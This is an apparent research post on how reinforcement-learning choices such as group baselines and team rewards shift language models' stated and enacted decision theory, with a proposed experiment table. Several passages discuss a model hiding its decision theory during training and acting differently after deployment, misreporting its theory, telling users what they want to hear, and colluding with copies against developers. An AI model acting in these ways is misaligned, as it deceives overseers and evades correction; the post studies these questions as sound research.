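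Companies increasingly train groups of agents to work on one task, and they probably reward the whole team for the result, which favours cooperation. People disagree about whether this also changes a model's decision theory. One commenter argued that training away from defection would push models towards UDT, FDT or EDT by the same process that pushed Kimi towards CDT, because these are the main theories a model already knows that support cooperating with a copy. But CDT also recommends cooperating for a team reward, so the model's theory need not change. The Kimi result makes the commenter's view more plausible, since it shows that training on behaviour can spill over into endorsement, though the effect of team rewards on endorsement still needs to be tested directly.

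FDT is a niche subject, and people who bring it up usually like it. A commenter suggested that models infer this and give the answer the user is likely to want. This probably affects some conversations, but it can't easily explain the 100 out of 100 result, because that question asked for the correct decision theory without naming any, though even asking that may suggest a certain kind of user. Putting the question in different contexts, such as a philosophy exam or an economics homework problem, would help test this.

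All these explanations concern what models say. Another commenter saw a tension between the theory and the benchmark, and suggested that training might be teaching models to misreport their decision theory. They wanted a benchmark of what models do in real decision environments. That would be useful, but a mismatch between what models say and what they do wouldn't have to mean dishonesty. A model that has never faced a copy of itself in training has had no occasion to make its stated theory and its choices agree.

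### Would a reward-seeking model follow CDT?

Alex Mallen, of Redwood Research, argued in 2026 that a *reward-seeker*, a model whose goal is to get reward in its current episode, would probably act on CDT outside training too. The argument applies only if training produces this goal, and many models might behave well in training for other reasons.

Mallen starts from the fact that standard algorithms select actions that cause high reward. He grants that this doesn't determine how a model will behave outside training, because a model with a different decision theory could act as causal decision theory recommends during training and then stop doing so.

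He thinks a reward-seeker wouldn't do this. Suppose it gave up some reward in this episode because doing so was good evidence that similar models were doing the same in other episodes. Training counts only the reward from this episode, so it would make that behaviour less likely. The model could avoid this by hiding its decision theory until training was over, but that would serve a goal beyond the current episode, and a reward-seeker has no such goals. So it has no reason to protect its decision theory from training.

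The conclusion applies only to behaviour. Mallen notes that a reward-seeker might endorse EDT in a philosophy discussion if it expected a reward for doing so, and that it might well change its decision theory after long reflection. He is also less sure about models that want lasting influence, because they respond to selection pressures outside the training algorithm. He thinks pooling rewards across a team gives agents that follow CDT an incentive to cooperate without changing their decision theory, so he doesn't count team rewards as an exception.

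A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that a model which understands its situation could use FDT to maximise reward all along. It would reason that its actions give it evidence about its environment after deployment but not during training. It would therefore score as well as a CDT model in training and behave differently later.

I find this objection fairly persuasive for ordinary tasks. With no predictor or copy around, FDT, EDT and CDT recommend the same action, so training can't favour one over another. Mallen's point about hiding doesn't help, because this model is openly applying its own theory, which agrees with CDT on these tasks.

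The objection is weaker for training with copies. An EDT agent defects if it knows its own probability of cooperating, so training doesn't change its behaviour. An FDT agent cooperates because it sees that the same decision procedure sets both copies' probabilities, and the update then makes cooperating less likely. Training on twin dilemmas could therefore remove FDT behaviour without changing an EDT agent that knows its own policy. Outside training, that EDT agent might cooperate with a copy whenever it was less sure of its policy.

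We can't tell from the Kimi experiment whether Mallen is right, because nobody has shown that Kimi is a reward-seeker. Training on behaviour also changed what the model endorses, which Mallen didn't predict.

People disagree about whether CDT behaviour would be desirable. Models that don't cooperate with their copies might find it harder to work together against their developers, which some commenters on the note consider a rare safety benefit that requires no extra work. The note's researchers partly agree, but they worry that CDT agents would be more likely to fight each other inside a company's systems, and that CDT overlooks forms of cooperation that could matter greatly for the long-term future.

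### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only the baseline, critic or normalisation in a fixed game and then measures decision-theoretic behaviour, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does. The Kimi set-up would be a good starting point, since it needs few resources and has already produced an effect.

The table lists eight conditions, the first six of which use the twin payoffs and groups of 16. The steps are calculated predictions for a simplified one-parameter model that currently cooperates half the time. Positive numbers favour cooperating.

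| Condition | Predicted average step |
|---|---|
| 1. Answers play their own group, group average subtracted (as with Kimi) | −0.27 |
| 2. Answers play a second group, group average subtracted | −0.23 |
| 3. As in 2, but with no baseline | −0.25, with more noise |
| 4. As in 2, but divided by the group's standard deviation | −0.48 |
| 5. Each answer plays against itself, group average subtracted | +0.23 |
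| 6. As in 5, but with a critic that sees the copy's move | 0 |
| 7. Data from two versions of the model, one pooled baseline | +0.55 |
| 8. As in 7, but with a separate baseline for each version | −0.21 |

Conditions 1 to 4 should all end in defection, at different speeds. Conditions 5 and 6 test shared randomness by using each answer as both players' moves, so training should favour cooperation unless the critic's prediction cancels out the whole reward.

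Conditions 7 and 8 would be the most informative, because they use identical data and rewards but should push in opposite directions. One version of the model cooperates 70% of the time and the other 30%, and each plays against its own copies. Cooperating still lowers a player's own reward by 1 but now raises its copy's by 20, so the difference between the versions is large enough to matter. The update has to compute every score function at the learner's current weights and leave out importance ratios. Both versions should come from the same training run, because the pooled baseline will also reinforce any other differences in how the more cooperative version writes.

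Every run should start from a checkpoint that cooperates about half the time, not from the original Kimi. The original rarely favoured CDT on the survey question, so any fall in that rate would be hard to detect.

Two controls would help to interpret the results. In the first, the prompt describes the opponent as an unrelated program whose choice is already fixed, so every theory recommends defecting. If endorsement of CDT rises as much as it did with copies, learning to defect is enough to explain the rise. In the second, the model answers without writing out any reasoning. If endorsement still changes, reinforcing causal arguments can't be the whole explanation.

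Each run should record the following:

- how often the model cooperates in new games, with copies and with strangers
- its answers to DTBench's attitude questions, sampled many times and sorted by topic
- its favourite decision theory, asked in several different contexts
- its score on the capability questions, to check for general damage (the trained Kimi still got almost 90% right)
- how selfishly it plays the Dictator Game

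With five runs for each condition and control, the experiment would need 50 runs and about 1.8 million sampled answers. Fewer runs would be risky because a quarter of Piche and colleagues' Qwen runs ended differently from the rest.

If endorsement follows behaviour, sympathy for CDT should rise in conditions 1 to 4 and 8, fall in 5 and 7, and stay about the same in 6. To test whether scoring choices affect only the speed of learning, researchers should compare conditions 1 to 4 once the models reach the same cooperation rate, not after the same number of steps. If the models then differ in how often they endorse CDT, the choice of scoring or baseline has affected more than speed.

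The earlier helping game could test whether the models are learning causal reasoning or a cruder association. In groups of two, the relative-success bias should train a model not to help, whereas playing against a second group should train it to help. If the model that learns not to help also comes to favour CDT more, it has probably learned to associate CDT with selfish-looking moves, because an agent following CDT would have helped.
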